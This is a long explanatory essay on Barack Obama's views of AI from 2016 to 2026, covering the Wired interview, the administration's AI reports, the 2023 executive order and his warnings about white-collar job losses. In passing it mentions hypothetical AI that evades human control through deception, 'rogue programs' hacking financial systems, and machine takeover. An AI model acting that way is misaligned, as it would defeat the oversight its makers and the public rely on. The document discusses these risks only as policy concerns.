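# Barack Obama's views on advanced AI, 2016 to 2026

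## What Obama said about AI as president in 2016

Barack Obama, President of the United States from 2009 to 2017, addressed artificial intelligence (AI) in 2016, his last full year in office, and has returned to it since. At the time, he treated human-level AI as a distant prospect and jobs and security as nearer problems. He later warned more sharply about jobs, and in September 2026 he told fellow Democrats that AI could be dangerous if nobody got on top of it.

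The main source for Obama's views on AI in 2016 is a conversation in *Wired*, an American technology magazine whose November issue he guest-edited. MIT News reported that he chose Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, to discuss AI with him. Scott Dadich, the magazine's editor-in-chief, moderated. The three met at the White House in August, according to *Obama*, Futurism's write-up of the interview, and *Wired* published the text online on 12 October. On the same day, the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the administration's first report on AI.

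### The terms

Obama based his argument on a distinction between specialised and general AI. Specialised AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or steering a car. Official documents of the time call it "Narrow AI". All AI in use in 2016 was specialised. General AI, which Obama called "generalized AI", would do most intellectual tasks about as well as people.

Superintelligence would go well past that. Inverse, a science and culture site, quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The singularity is a hypothetical point after which self-improving AI changes the world faster than people can follow. In the supposed route to it, people build an AI good enough to design a better one, that AI designs a better one still, and machine intelligence rapidly outpaces human intelligence. The Council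 described this process in its October report but doubted, in a footnote, that such explosive growth was likely or even possible. Machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after passing the human level.

### The argument of the interview

Obama said AI had been "seeping into our lives in all sorts of ways", and that people failed to notice because films had taught them to look for something else. The Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence* reports his description of the film version, in which computers outgrow people, decide that people are not much use, and drug them or put them in the Matrix. He was describing general AI, and his impression from talking to his top science advisers was that "we're still a reasonably long way away from that". He still thought it worth some attention, partly because the questions it raises about choice and free will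 also apply to specialised AI.

The problems Obama saw came from specialised AI. It was already used in medicine, transport and electricity distribution, and he expected it to make the economy far more productive. But he said it might also eliminate jobs, and added, "It could increase inequality. It could suppress wages." He described himself as optimistic about the total number of jobs, because earlier technologies had created new work and living standards had generally risen. He was concerned about who would gain. In the passage that Futurism quotes, he said that highly skilled people "do very well in these systems", and that most people were worrying about whether a machine would take their job and gave little thought to the singularity.

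Obama also discussed the values built into AI. Self-driving cars could drastically reduce traffic deaths, but someone has to decide in advance whether a car should hit a pedestrian or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. "It's a moral decision, and who's setting up those rules?" Obama asked. He wanted government to start with "a relatively light touch" and spend heavily on research. He thought officials would have to become more involved as a technology matured, so that the regulations reflected values that many people share.

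On security, Obama gave a more concrete example, which the entertainment site Uproxx reproduced. He described an algorithm whose only instruction was to "penetrate the nuclear codes and figure out how to launch some missiles". If it could teach itself and was good at the job, he said, "then you've got problems". Such a program needs no general intelligence or goals of its own, because a person supplies the goal. He said he had therefore told his national security team, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry about hostile governments and groups getting into other people's systems. He thought this was much the same as existing cybersecurity work, except that the attackers would be better at it.

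*President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More* (Schneier, 2016), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, quotes a related passage in which Obama said medicine was a better model for defence than walls. Walls can't keep out an airborne flu, but governments can build systems that detect an outbreak early and get vaccines made quickly. Obama suggested that the same approach might help with "the AI threats".

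### Distant or harmless

The longest version of his remarks on takeover appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on the risks of very capable AI. Obama mentioned Elon Musk's concern about superintelligent machines and said "there's some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was on the way. He said that if people could see it coming over "three decades, five decades", their children or grandchildren would be able to "figure it out". He added that it might never come, since some people argued the problem was much more complicated than it looked.

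Obama said that general AI was distant, but in the remarks the press carried in 2016, he never said it would be harmless. The "yet" in his order to the security team implies that it could become a worry later. In his missile example, even a specialised system causes a catastrophe.

Besides saying that the danger was distant, Obama offered the reassurance that there would be warning. A danger decades away can safely be left to the grandchildren only if it approaches slowly and visibly, and his confidence that they would cope depends on that condition. He offered benchmarks as the way to meet it, but did not say what anyone should do once a benchmark had been passed.

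Researchers argued over the same distinction that year. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the field's main American scientific society when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 replies: none said within 10 years, 7.5 percent said 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent said more than 25 years and 25 percent said never. Etzioni published the result under a headline to the effect that most experts did not see much of a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that this did not follow. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They asked whether anyone should ignore a catastrophic risk just because most experts place it more than 25 years off, and pointed out that Etzioni could as well have announced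 that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Obama did not make Etzioni's mistake in his interview, though a reader who skimmed it could easily have thought he did.

### What his administration wrote

In the cover letter to the October report, John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, his chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years. In the report itself, the Council's technology committee agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". Obama's "reasonably long way" expressed the same view less precisely, and Holdren was presumably among the advisers he had in mind.

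The committee was blunter than the president about long-term risk, writing that concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This is a decent argument if there is plenty of time and if the habits and tools that make today's systems safe carry over to much stronger ones. The committee had given reasons for the long timescale, but it asserted without support that the methods would carry over.

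Professional AI associations had told the White House something similar. The government had asked for public comments that summer and received 161. In the selection that MIRI published, Stephen Smith wrote for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, though he also wanted public money for a discipline of AI safety engineering. Sven Koenig, writing for a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come. Andrew Critch of MIRI, who was in the minority, warned that trial and error works well enough for ordinary machine learning but would be the wrong approach to the final development of superintelligent machines.

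Obama's benchmarks have a counterpart in the October report, under the name of milestones. Researchers at the government's workshops had suggested three kinds of evidence that general AI might be getting close:

- one system handles a wider range of loosely defined tasks, as a robot would that cleaned a house as capably as a person;
- one method does work that used to require several;
- somebody solves a hard technical problem such as transfer learning, which means applying what a system has learned in one task to a different one.

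The Council recommended that its own subcommittee watch for such milestones and report them to senior officials. It also noted that this monitoring depended partly on commercial laboratories, which were then publishing most of their findings, and that outsiders would have more trouble following their progress if competition made them secretive.

The second report, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), came out on 20 December. Its cover letter repeats the 20-year forecast, changing only "very unlikely" to "unlikely". Holdren and Smith signed this letter too, along with three economic and domestic policy officials. None of them explained the change, which may be only an edit.

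The December report is mostly about jobs lost to automation. It puts the share of jobs under threat over a decade or two at 9 to 47 percent, a wide range because the underlying studies used different methods. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had AI experts judge whole occupations and arrived at 47 percent. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked at the separate tasks inside each job. Since most jobs include something that is hard to automate, they found only 9 percent at risk of disappearing completely. For comparison, closing or shrinking businesses already eliminate about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, and slightly more new jobs replace them.

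Obama's economists went further than he had with Ito. A box in their report, titled "The End of Work?", considers the possibility, which they called speculative, that AI will replace so much human labour that society needs some way other than wages to share out what it produces. The cover letter asks for "aggressive policy action" to help workers who lose out. This is compatible with the president's light touch, since he was talking about rules for the technology and they were talking about schooling, unemployment insurance and wages.

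In February 2016, the Council of Economic Advisers matched Frey and Osborne's automation scores to the median hourly wage in each occupation. *Technology and Innovation*, a chapter of that year's Economic Report of the President, gives the median score for each pay band: 0.83 for occupations paying under $20 an hour, 0.31 for those paying $20 to $40, and 0.04 for those paying more. So half of the low-paid occupations scored 0.83 or higher. By December this had become a statement that 83 percent of *jobs* paying under $20 an hour "would come under pressure from automation", although 0.83 was a median score and not a share of jobs.

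The median score of low-paid occupations is different from the share of low-paid jobs with a high score. If every low-paid occupation had scored exactly 0.83, the median would be 0.83, but the share of low-paid jobs with a high score would be 100 percent. The scores also measure whether technology could feasibly replace an occupation, not whether employers will replace it. The Washington Examiner's *White House* (2016) had already reported its own version of the figure in February, an 83 percent chance that robots would take low-wage workers' jobs. The finding that low-paid work was more exposed still holds, but the 83 percent should not be read as a forecast of jobs lost.

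### How people took it in 2016

Most of the coverage was light and presented Obama's remarks as reassuring. Crosbie, in *Obama Reassures USA*, found it "both reassuring and a little worrying" that a robot takeover was on the president's radar at all, and concluded that jobs were the thing to worry about for now. Uproxx concluded that Obama had eased people's fears of robots. *Obama Talks Artificial Intelligence, Jobs* (2016), on the careers site Dice, was more exact, describing him as calm about a Matrix-like future but much more concerned about employment. SiliconANGLE's *Barack Obama on artificial 'white male' intelligence* praised the interview and covered Ito's concern that the people building AI were mostly white men, which raised a fair question about whose values they would build into it.

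The October report received a more muted response. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) pointed to the line about "little impact on current policy". Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) said the administration had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators and was not pushing for broad regulation. MIRI responded most warmly, calling the result "very promising" because the government had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities.

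A comment under Schneier's post gives some idea of how people viewed AI at the time. The reader could not believe that the president had spoken of "AI threats" in a serious discussion of cybersecurity, and suspected that the transcriber had misheard "AV".

### How the forecast has held up

Obama's "three decades, five decades" meant 2046 to 2066, and his officials' 20 years ran to 2036. In the survey that the Council used as its example of expert opinion, half of the AI researchers thought human-level general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports that survey, puts the median respondent's even odds at around 2040 to 2050 and 90 percent odds at 2075. Anyone who gives even odds for 2040 can hardly think human-level AI very unlikely by 2036, so Holdren and Smith were more sceptical than many of the researchers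 their own report cites. They may have had good reason to be. The blog Slate Star Codex later complained that Müller and Bostrom had drawn too many of their experts from futurist conferences, and the fellows whom Etzioni polled were more sceptical than those in the survey, although he had asked them about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than human-level AI.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review of the field, compares two large surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The median date for a 50% chance was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, a shift of 13 years. The later estimate is still close to the earliest date in Obama's range. "Three decades" was a reasonable summary of researchers' views in 2016 and remained so in 2023.

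It is unwise to rely heavily on any of these years, because the answers depend so much on how the question is worded. The same 2023 respondents who said 2047 did not reach even odds until 2116 when asked when all *occupations* would become fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same question.

People who follow AI closely now expect general AI much sooner. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a forecasting exercise gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The participants are not typical experts. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the exercise helps to track a particular worldview, in which AI takes over AI research and capabilities surge. Their forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth, and too high on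 how much the public would care.

Some company leaders have made even bolder predictions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and contrasts him with experts who foresee slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts since June 2025, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that respondents spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The median panellist expects AI to rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040, which would be an enormous change but does not require general AI.

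The panellists also disagree widely with one another. In 2025 a quarter of them gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30 percent.

No system yet meets the Council's definition of general AI, so Obama's own forecast has held so far. None of the fellows Etzioni surveyed expected superintelligence within a decade, and they were right. His officials' view that general AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years looks overconfident, because ten of those years remain and the 2030 median forecast falls well within them. Obama's other claim, that people would see general AI coming, has been partly tested. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have reached two of the milestones from the 2016 workshops. They use one method for translation, programming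 and mathematics, and they apply what they learn in one of these to the others. Obama had expected his children's or grandchildren's generation to watch for such signs.

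## From leaving office to the Biden executive order, 2017 to 2023

For six years after his conversation with Joi Ito, Obama mostly mentioned AI in passing, in speeches on other subjects. Then, on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Within days, Obama had published a statement supporting the order, recorded a long interview about it and released a reading list on AI. Aides were also telling reporters that he had spent months helping with the order.

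### Jobs and disinformation, 2017 to 2022

Obama gave his *Farewell Address* (2017) in Chicago three weeks after his economists published their report on automation. In its one passage on the subject, he said that "the relentless pace of automation", rather than foreign competition, would cause the next economic dislocations and eliminate many good middle-class jobs. He asked for better schooling, stronger unions, an updated safety net and a tax system that those who gained most could not avoid. The speech was about the health of democracy, and he worried about automation because people who feel left behind become cynical and divided. He did not mention AI by name or discuss superintelligence.

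In May 2017 Obama spoke at a food and innovation summit in Milan, his first speech to an international audience since leaving office. According to Fortune, he talked about inequality, climate change and work, and included AI among the technologies that could help or harm. He had earlier discussed with Ito the moral question of whom a self-driving car should hit. In Milan he talked about what such cars could mean for the three or four million Americans who drive for a living. He wanted society to spread work around, so that a few people did not work 80 or 90 hours a week for huge incomes while others had nothing to do. He also admitted that as president he had not entirely succeeded in planning for the industries that technology would eliminate in 20 or 30 years. Fortune's account does not mention superintelligence.

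He went a little further in July 2018, in his Nelson Mandela Annual Lecture in Johannesburg. The lecture was mostly about Mandela's life and the future of democracy, as CBS News (2018) reported, but ITWeb quotes him as saying that AI "is here and it is accelerating" and would make it harder to give everybody meaningful work. Four years before ChatGPT, he already suggested considering a universal income and a review of the working week, which are among his more radical ideas about work.

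Obama gave a speech on disinformation at Stanford University in April 2022 (full text in Hendrix 2022, *Transcript*). Nearly all of it concerns social media. He discussed AI in a few sentences and again did not mention superintelligence. He warned that "with the emergence of AI, disinformation will grow more sophisticated", and said he had seen deepfakes (convincing faked videos) in which he appeared to say things he had never said. He thought that without standards, the implications for elections, courts and the whole social order were "frightening and profound".

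The Stanford speech matters more for its argument about regulation, which Obama later applied to AI almost unchanged. He said that a meat-packing company with a secret technique for keeping hot dogs fresh doesn't have to reveal it to the world, but does have to tell the meat inspector. He wanted technology companies to open their systems to researchers and regulators in the same way, and added that even the people who build ranking algorithms are sometimes unsure what the algorithms will do.

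OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot anyone could try for free, in November 2022. People who had mainly encountered AI inside other products could now ask it for an essay or code and judge the answer themselves. Bloomberg's *Books we read in 2023 to prepare us for the future* (2024) describes the surge of news coverage and political debate that followed the release. *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order that looks strong* (Jones, 2023) notes that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, each visited Congress more than once in 2023 to advise on AI.

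### His part in the order

Obama's own words are the firmest evidence. In his statement of 30 October, which Santa Cruz Works' *Obama on Biden's Executive Order* reproduces, he called the order "an important step in the right direction" and urged Congress to fund the work. He mentioned "the industry leaders I talk to" but did not claim a role in the order. In the interview he recorded the same day, he said he had emphasised certain points "in conversations with" the administration.

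Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, told ABC News that "Former President Obama's advice has been critical to our aggressive strategy" on AI. Obama's and Biden's offices also confirmed to the Washington Examiner that Obama had worked behind the scenes for months. The Examiner credited NBC News with reporting his involvement.

The details come from unnamed sources. According to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House's* (2023), Biden and Obama discussed AI by telephone and over lunch in June 2023, and Obama then joined conversations with Zients, the deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed and the national security adviser Jake Sullivan. A senior official in Obama's office said Obama had played a key role in an agreement with AI companies to encourage testing of new models before release. The agreement was part of the voluntary commitments that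 the White House obtained from 15 companies before Biden signed the order. Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, add that Obama met company leaders, pressed them on bias, discrimination and national security, and discussed regulation with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader.

The claim that Obama "helped draft" the policy comes from unnamed aides, but the activities they described were meetings, calls and advice. Neither report identifies a provision that he wrote or changed. Aides to both Obama and Biden also had an interest in presenting the order as a joint achievement. Obama clearly advised the White House and talked to the companies, but there is no public evidence of how much he influenced the text.

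In his statement, Obama said it made sense for governments and companies to concentrate on extreme risks, and that nobody with an internet connection should be able to make a new kind of smallpox, get hold of nuclear codes or attack vital infrastructure. He had given the nuclear codes example in 2016 too. But he was glad that the administration was also working on problems that could be far more common, especially the erosion of a shared basis of facts. He drew a lesson from social media, where a few people had made most of the decisions with almost no oversight, and much of the damage had happened before anyone recognised it.

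The groups he praised for their work on AI included the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether very capable AI will do what its makers intend. On 3 November he published a list of the books, articles and podcasts that had shaped his views over the past year. According to EPIC (2023), a privacy group, the list included a governance framework that EPIC had written with two other organisations critical of the technology industry. He was evidently listening both to people worried about discrimination and privacy and to people worried about advanced AI, who often disagree about which danger deserves attention.

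### What the order required

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 consists mostly of instructions to federal agencies, since a president cannot make new law by executive order. Its opening section lists harms that irresponsible use of AI could worsen, including fraud, disinformation, worker displacement and risks to national security (The White House, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023).

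The strongest provision imposed a reporting duty on companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broad, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The definition gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last example resembles the risk of machines taking over, which Obama had told his security team in 2016 not to worry about as much yet.

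These companies had to tell the government about three things:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous.

Biden set the threshold by computing power until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. A company had to report if training a model took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. For models that learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, the figure was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, starting at a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size would need about 12 days at full capacity to reach the main threshold:

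10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

No publicly known model had used that much computing power when Biden signed the order, so the duty in practice applied to the next generation of frontier models.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. The Act gave him the authority to make developers report, but the order did not create a licensing system or let officials block a model simply because it had done badly in a test.

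Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, to write guidelines for red-team testing of AI. He asked the Council of Economic Advisers to report on AI's effects on the labour market, and the Labor Department to draw up principles for employers and examine how agencies could help people who lost their jobs to AI. He told the Commerce Department to study ways of labelling and detecting AI-generated material, including watermarking, and then write guidance for federal agencies. The order did not require private companies to add watermarks.

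### The Decoder interview

Obama gave his fullest account of AI in these years to Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, in an episode of the podcast *Decoder* recorded a few hours after Biden signed the order. The transcript, reposted in AIPressRoom's *Barack Obama on AI, free speech, and the future of the internet*, shows that he had revised his view of how fast AI was progressing. He recalled that when his administration wrote its 2016 report, people thought AI was enormously promising but suspected that "we may be overhyping how quick it's going to come". Over the previous year or two, he said, even those building large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, had started to realise it was "moving faster and is potentially even more powerful" than they had imagined. He said that AI would change the whole economy if it proved as powerful as its proponents expected, and that,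 having looked into it more, he thought it was "going to be that disruptive".

Much of his evidence came from people in the industry. One executive, whom he described as sober and experienced, had told him that the best comparison for AI was electricity. Obama acknowledged that there was "no shortage of hyperbole in the tech world", but he believed the executive. He also said he had talked to officials and academics and tried some of the tools. In 2016 his science advisers had told him that general AI was a long way off. By 2023 he was relying more on people who were building the technology, who had better information but also a commercial interest in AI.

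He gave no date for general AI and did not mention superintelligence. When Patel remarked that "AI doomers" (people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) were the most eager for regulation, Obama talked about the companies rather than that risk.

#### Safety and regulation

Obama first listed dangers from misuse, such as somebody in a basement using a powerful model to develop a new smallpox variant, or a non-state group hacking into critical infrastructure. In both cases, as in his missile example from 2016, a person supplies the harmful goal.

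He then turned from misuse to the alignment problem, the difficulty of making sure that an AI system does what its makers intend. He said that even the developers "aren't entirely confident about what these models are doing". He wanted them to disclose their safety protocols and tests, with independent verification, to prevent "rogue programs going off and hacking into our financial system". He did not explain how a program might go rogue, and this one phrase is not enough to attribute a theory of AI takeover to him. But it does describe a system acting against its makers' wishes, which he had treated in 2016 as a matter for films and later generations.

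Patel asked whether the big companies wanted regulation only to protect their position. Obama said people were right to be suspicious, but he had found "some genuine humility" among technology leaders and thought they had a commercial interest in avoiding a disaster. This did not settle Patel's question, because companies could want rules for that reason and still favor ones that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

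He rejected the view that any constraint on technology is bad. He said governments can overregulate, but that food standards, safe electric sockets and working brakes had helped create markets, and that airbags had not destroyed the car industry. Because models were changing so quickly, he wanted flexible rules and wanted people who understood the technology to spend some time in government. He also hoped officials would teach the public to treat AI as "a tool, not a buddy", and not to mistake a chatbot for another consciousness.

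#### Work and copyright

Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs* picked out the passages on employment, where Obama was most specific. He asked what would happen when AI could definitively do 10 percent of existing jobs better than people, though he did not offer the 10 percent as a forecast.

He also admitted that there had been "a little bit of naiveté" during his presidency, when people said the answer to poverty was to retrain workers and teach them all to code. That advice no longer worked if AI could write code better than all but the very best programmers, and research memos better than a third- or fourth-year lawyer. In 2016 his economists had found low-paid jobs the most exposed, and he had told Ito that highly skilled people did very well out of such technology, but now some highly skilled jobs were exposed too.

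Obama suggested paying more for work that AI could not do, such as nursing, teaching and childcare, and asked whether society would have to shorten the working week and share out jobs. He also thought more people might work as independent contractors, and asked where they would get healthcare and pensions. Slashdot described this as a concern about the link between health insurance and employment. That is a fair reading, since many Americans get insurance through an employer, but Obama did not use those words or propose a new system.

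Obama considered copyright a smaller issue. Authors and artists were suing AI companies for training models on their work without permission. Obama said he and his wife had sold plenty of books and were doing fine, and he expected people with legitimate claims to find ways to get paid through the courts and regulators. He thought this might slow language model development for a while but would be "a speed bump" in the long run.

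Obama wanted the law on deepfakes to distinguish between satire of a former president and a fake of a 13-year-old girl. He described himself as close to a free speech absolutist and doubted that any blanket rule would work.

### Objections and replies

Conservatives and business groups thought the order went too far. The free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity warned in *President Biden's Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration's Hostility* (2023) that such a broad expansion of oversight "risks hamstringing AI's promise to improve our lives". Obama's point about airbags is one reply, but it shows only that some regulation has been harmless or useful. The order's terms are a better reply, because the main reporting duty applied to only a handful of frontier companies and did not prevent them from releasing anything.

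Other critics thought the order did too little. The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) called it broad but limited by gaps in federal law. Defenders replied that Biden had used the powers he had. In IEEE Spectrum's *What You Need to Know About Biden's Sweeping AI Order* (2023), Lee Tiedrich of Duke University called it a "creative" package within the executive branch's reach. NAIAC's *In Support of the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2023), a statement from the government's own AI advisory committee, made a similar point. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, went further in its *Statement on the Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), arguing that government already had "vast existing authority" over many of the most pressing threats.

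Obama had expected this complaint. He told Patel that some people would ask, "Where's the teeth in this?", and answered that "this is just the start", with more to come over the next two to five years. His reply depended on someone building on the order. On the day Biden signed it, Senator Maria Cantwell said that Congress must legislate to create a permanent framework (Vote Smart, *Cantwell Applauds President Biden's Executive Order on AI*, 2023). Congress did not do so, which left the next president free to cancel the order. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

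## Warnings about jobs and calls for public rules, 2024 to mid-2026

Obama seems to have said little about AI in public in 2024. He returned to the subject in April 2025, less than three months after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Over the next year or so, he argued that AI was about to do to office work what automation and foreign trade had done to factory work, and that the public had almost no say in how a few companies were developing it.

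### Hamilton College, April 2025

On 3 April 2025 Obama spoke for an hour with Steven Tepper, the president of Hamilton College in Clinton, New York, before an audience the college put at more than 5,000. Tepper asked how future leaders should approach AI. Obama answered that AI would have more impact than the smartphone and arrive faster, because its uses went far beyond communication.

Obama used programming as his example, saying at Hamilton College that the advanced models available to companies "can code better than, let's call it 60, 70% of coders" (Rev transcript, *Obama Speaks at Hamilton College*). He thought the best programmers would use AI to get more done, but that a lot of routine, well-paid work was "going to go away". He expected the same in law firms and accounting, and said it would be as disruptive there as earlier changes were in steel mills and textiles.

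Obama cited no test or study for the 60 to 70 percent, and "let's call it" suggests a rough guess. He had used a higher figure in the 2023 *Decoder* interview, but only as a hypothetical, when he asked what would happen if AI could outdo all but the very best programmers. At Hamilton he was describing models that already existed.

He told the students that unless they were among the top 1 percent of programmers, they would be better off with a liberal arts education. He said machines could not yet tell stories as well as people, show compassion, inspire a child or get a team to believe in a common mission, and he did not expect they ever would. His advice depends on that expectation, but he gave no reason for it.

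Obama also asked how a society that produces plenty with less human labour should share what it produces, and where people would find purpose if they lost their work. He thought these questions might become pressing in five or ten years. In 2018 he had suggested considering a universal income, but at Hamilton he offered no policy.

### The post on X, May 2025

On 30 May Obama shared two articles with his nearly 130 million followers on X. According to Kos Mag's *Barack Obama and Steve Bannon agree on something* (2025), a repost of a USA Today report, he said the articles described AI's "rapidly accelerating impact" on work, the economy and daily life, and he called for public discussion of how to get the most from the technology while limiting the harm.

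The first article was an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Two days before Obama's post, VandeHei and Allen (2025) reported in *Axios AM* that Amodei thought AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The other article, from the New York Times, was about recent graduates. Their unemployment was concentrated in technical fields such as finance and computer science, where AI had improved fastest.

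VandeHei and Allen set out how Amodei and others expected this to happen. AI companies keep improving their models until they match people at more and more tasks, while the government says little and most workers don't notice. Then employers realise, almost all at once, how much they could save. They stop creating new jobs, stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace the staff they still have. Amodei suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. In his post, Obama did not take up this idea or endorse Amodei's numbers, though sharing the numbers with so many people gave them weight.

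### The attack from David Sacks

David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded to the post by warning Republicans against accepting Obama's "hyperbolic and unproven claims about AI job loss", according to Benzinga's *Obama's AI Job Loss Warnings Aren't Accidental, Says David Sacks*. He called such warnings part of an "influence operation" to bring about "Global AI Governance". He blamed billionaires associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and has funded a lot of work on AI risk. Sacks thought the worst danger from AI was that governments would use it to control everyone.

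Sacks was right that the forecast was unproven, but his charge of a coordinated campaign is much weaker, at least against Obama. Benzinga reports no evidence that connects Obama's post to these donors, and Obama had been warning about automation since his farewell address in 2017. In the post, he asked for a discussion and did not mention any international body. Steve Bannon, a strategist in Trump's first White House, had also told Axios that entry-level jobs for people under 30 were "going to be eviscerated", and he is unlikely to be part of a campaign for global governance.

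Obama does not appear to have replied. VandeHei and Allen wrote in *Axios AM* on 4 June that critics found Amodei alarmist for leaving out the new jobs and wealth that AI might create, while Obama and others thought he was telling an important truth. Sacks returned to the subject in August, arguing in a post on X that people were still firmly in control of AI and that fears about jobs were overhyped (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*).

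In November, Adelstein, a defender of longtermism (the view that the interests of future generations should count heavily in today's decisions), responded to Sacks's wider theory. Adelstein told Fortune (2025) that the supposed campaign was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks believed, and that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss rather than the fears the billionaires talk about. Obama's post fits that description, since it was about work and did not mention extinction.

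### What the employment evidence can show

Obama's claim about AI's coding ability has held up, because models have become much better at programming since April 2025. This does not mean 60 to 70 percent of programmers will lose their jobs, because programmers also work out what a client needs, check other people's code and take responsibility when something breaks. Employers may use better tools to cut staff or to produce more software with the same staff.

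*AI on the Job* (Lattanzio, 2025) presents estimates from the job site Indeed that AI could transform about 75 percent of a software developer's tasks and less than 40 percent of a nurse's, but that only 1 percent of skills were at high risk of automation. These estimates support Obama's view that well-paid desk work was now likely to change, though they measure exposure to AI rather than job losses.

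Displacement means that people have lost work to machines, and it is much harder to measure. An economist would need to show that employment fell in exposed occupations compared with similar but less exposed ones, and rule out other causes. High unemployment among recent graduates is consistent with displacement, but the figures don't establish the cause. Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which would have hurt many of the same young applicants.

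Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are different again, because they rest on an employer's own explanation. A company that hired too many people may prefer to credit AI for the cuts. On the other hand, a company that really is replacing people may not need to lay anyone off. Suppose it employs 100 junior analysts, 15 percent of them leave each year, and it stops hiring replacements. After two years it has about 72 left:

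100 × 0.85² ≈ 72

More than a quarter of the jobs have disappeared without any layoffs. Amodei expected the losses to begin this way, so a count of announced layoffs could miss much of what he predicted.

His forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030, so it is too early to say that it has failed. American unemployment was still far below 10 percent in mid-2026, which rules out only the fastest version of the forecast. Axios (2026) reported on 30 June that several leading figures in Silicon Valley, including heads of AI companies, had softened their warnings about job losses. It added that OpenAI and Anthropic were rumoured to be about to sell shares to the public, and that consumers were growing hostile to AI. Critics had dismissed the original warnings as hype for the product, and the new reassurance came at an equally convenient time, so employment data are a better guide than either.

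### Hartford and Erie, June and September 2025

Obama was more emphatic at the Connecticut Forum in Hartford on 17 June 2025, in a conversation with the historian Heather Cox Richardson. "This AI revolution is not made up, it's not overhyped," he said, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He guaranteed the audience would start to see shifts in white-collar work. He gave no figures, but said he had been talking backstage to people from local businesses.

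Most of the evening was about democracy, and CT Mirror (2025) noted that Obama barely touched on the day's news. He described AI as the next in a series of disruptions. He argued that globalisation and the internet had already widened inequality and weakened people's trust in one another, and that AI would speed this up at a time when trust was probably as low as it had ever been in his lifetime. He thought most big problems, including AI, were hard because people had trouble cooperating.

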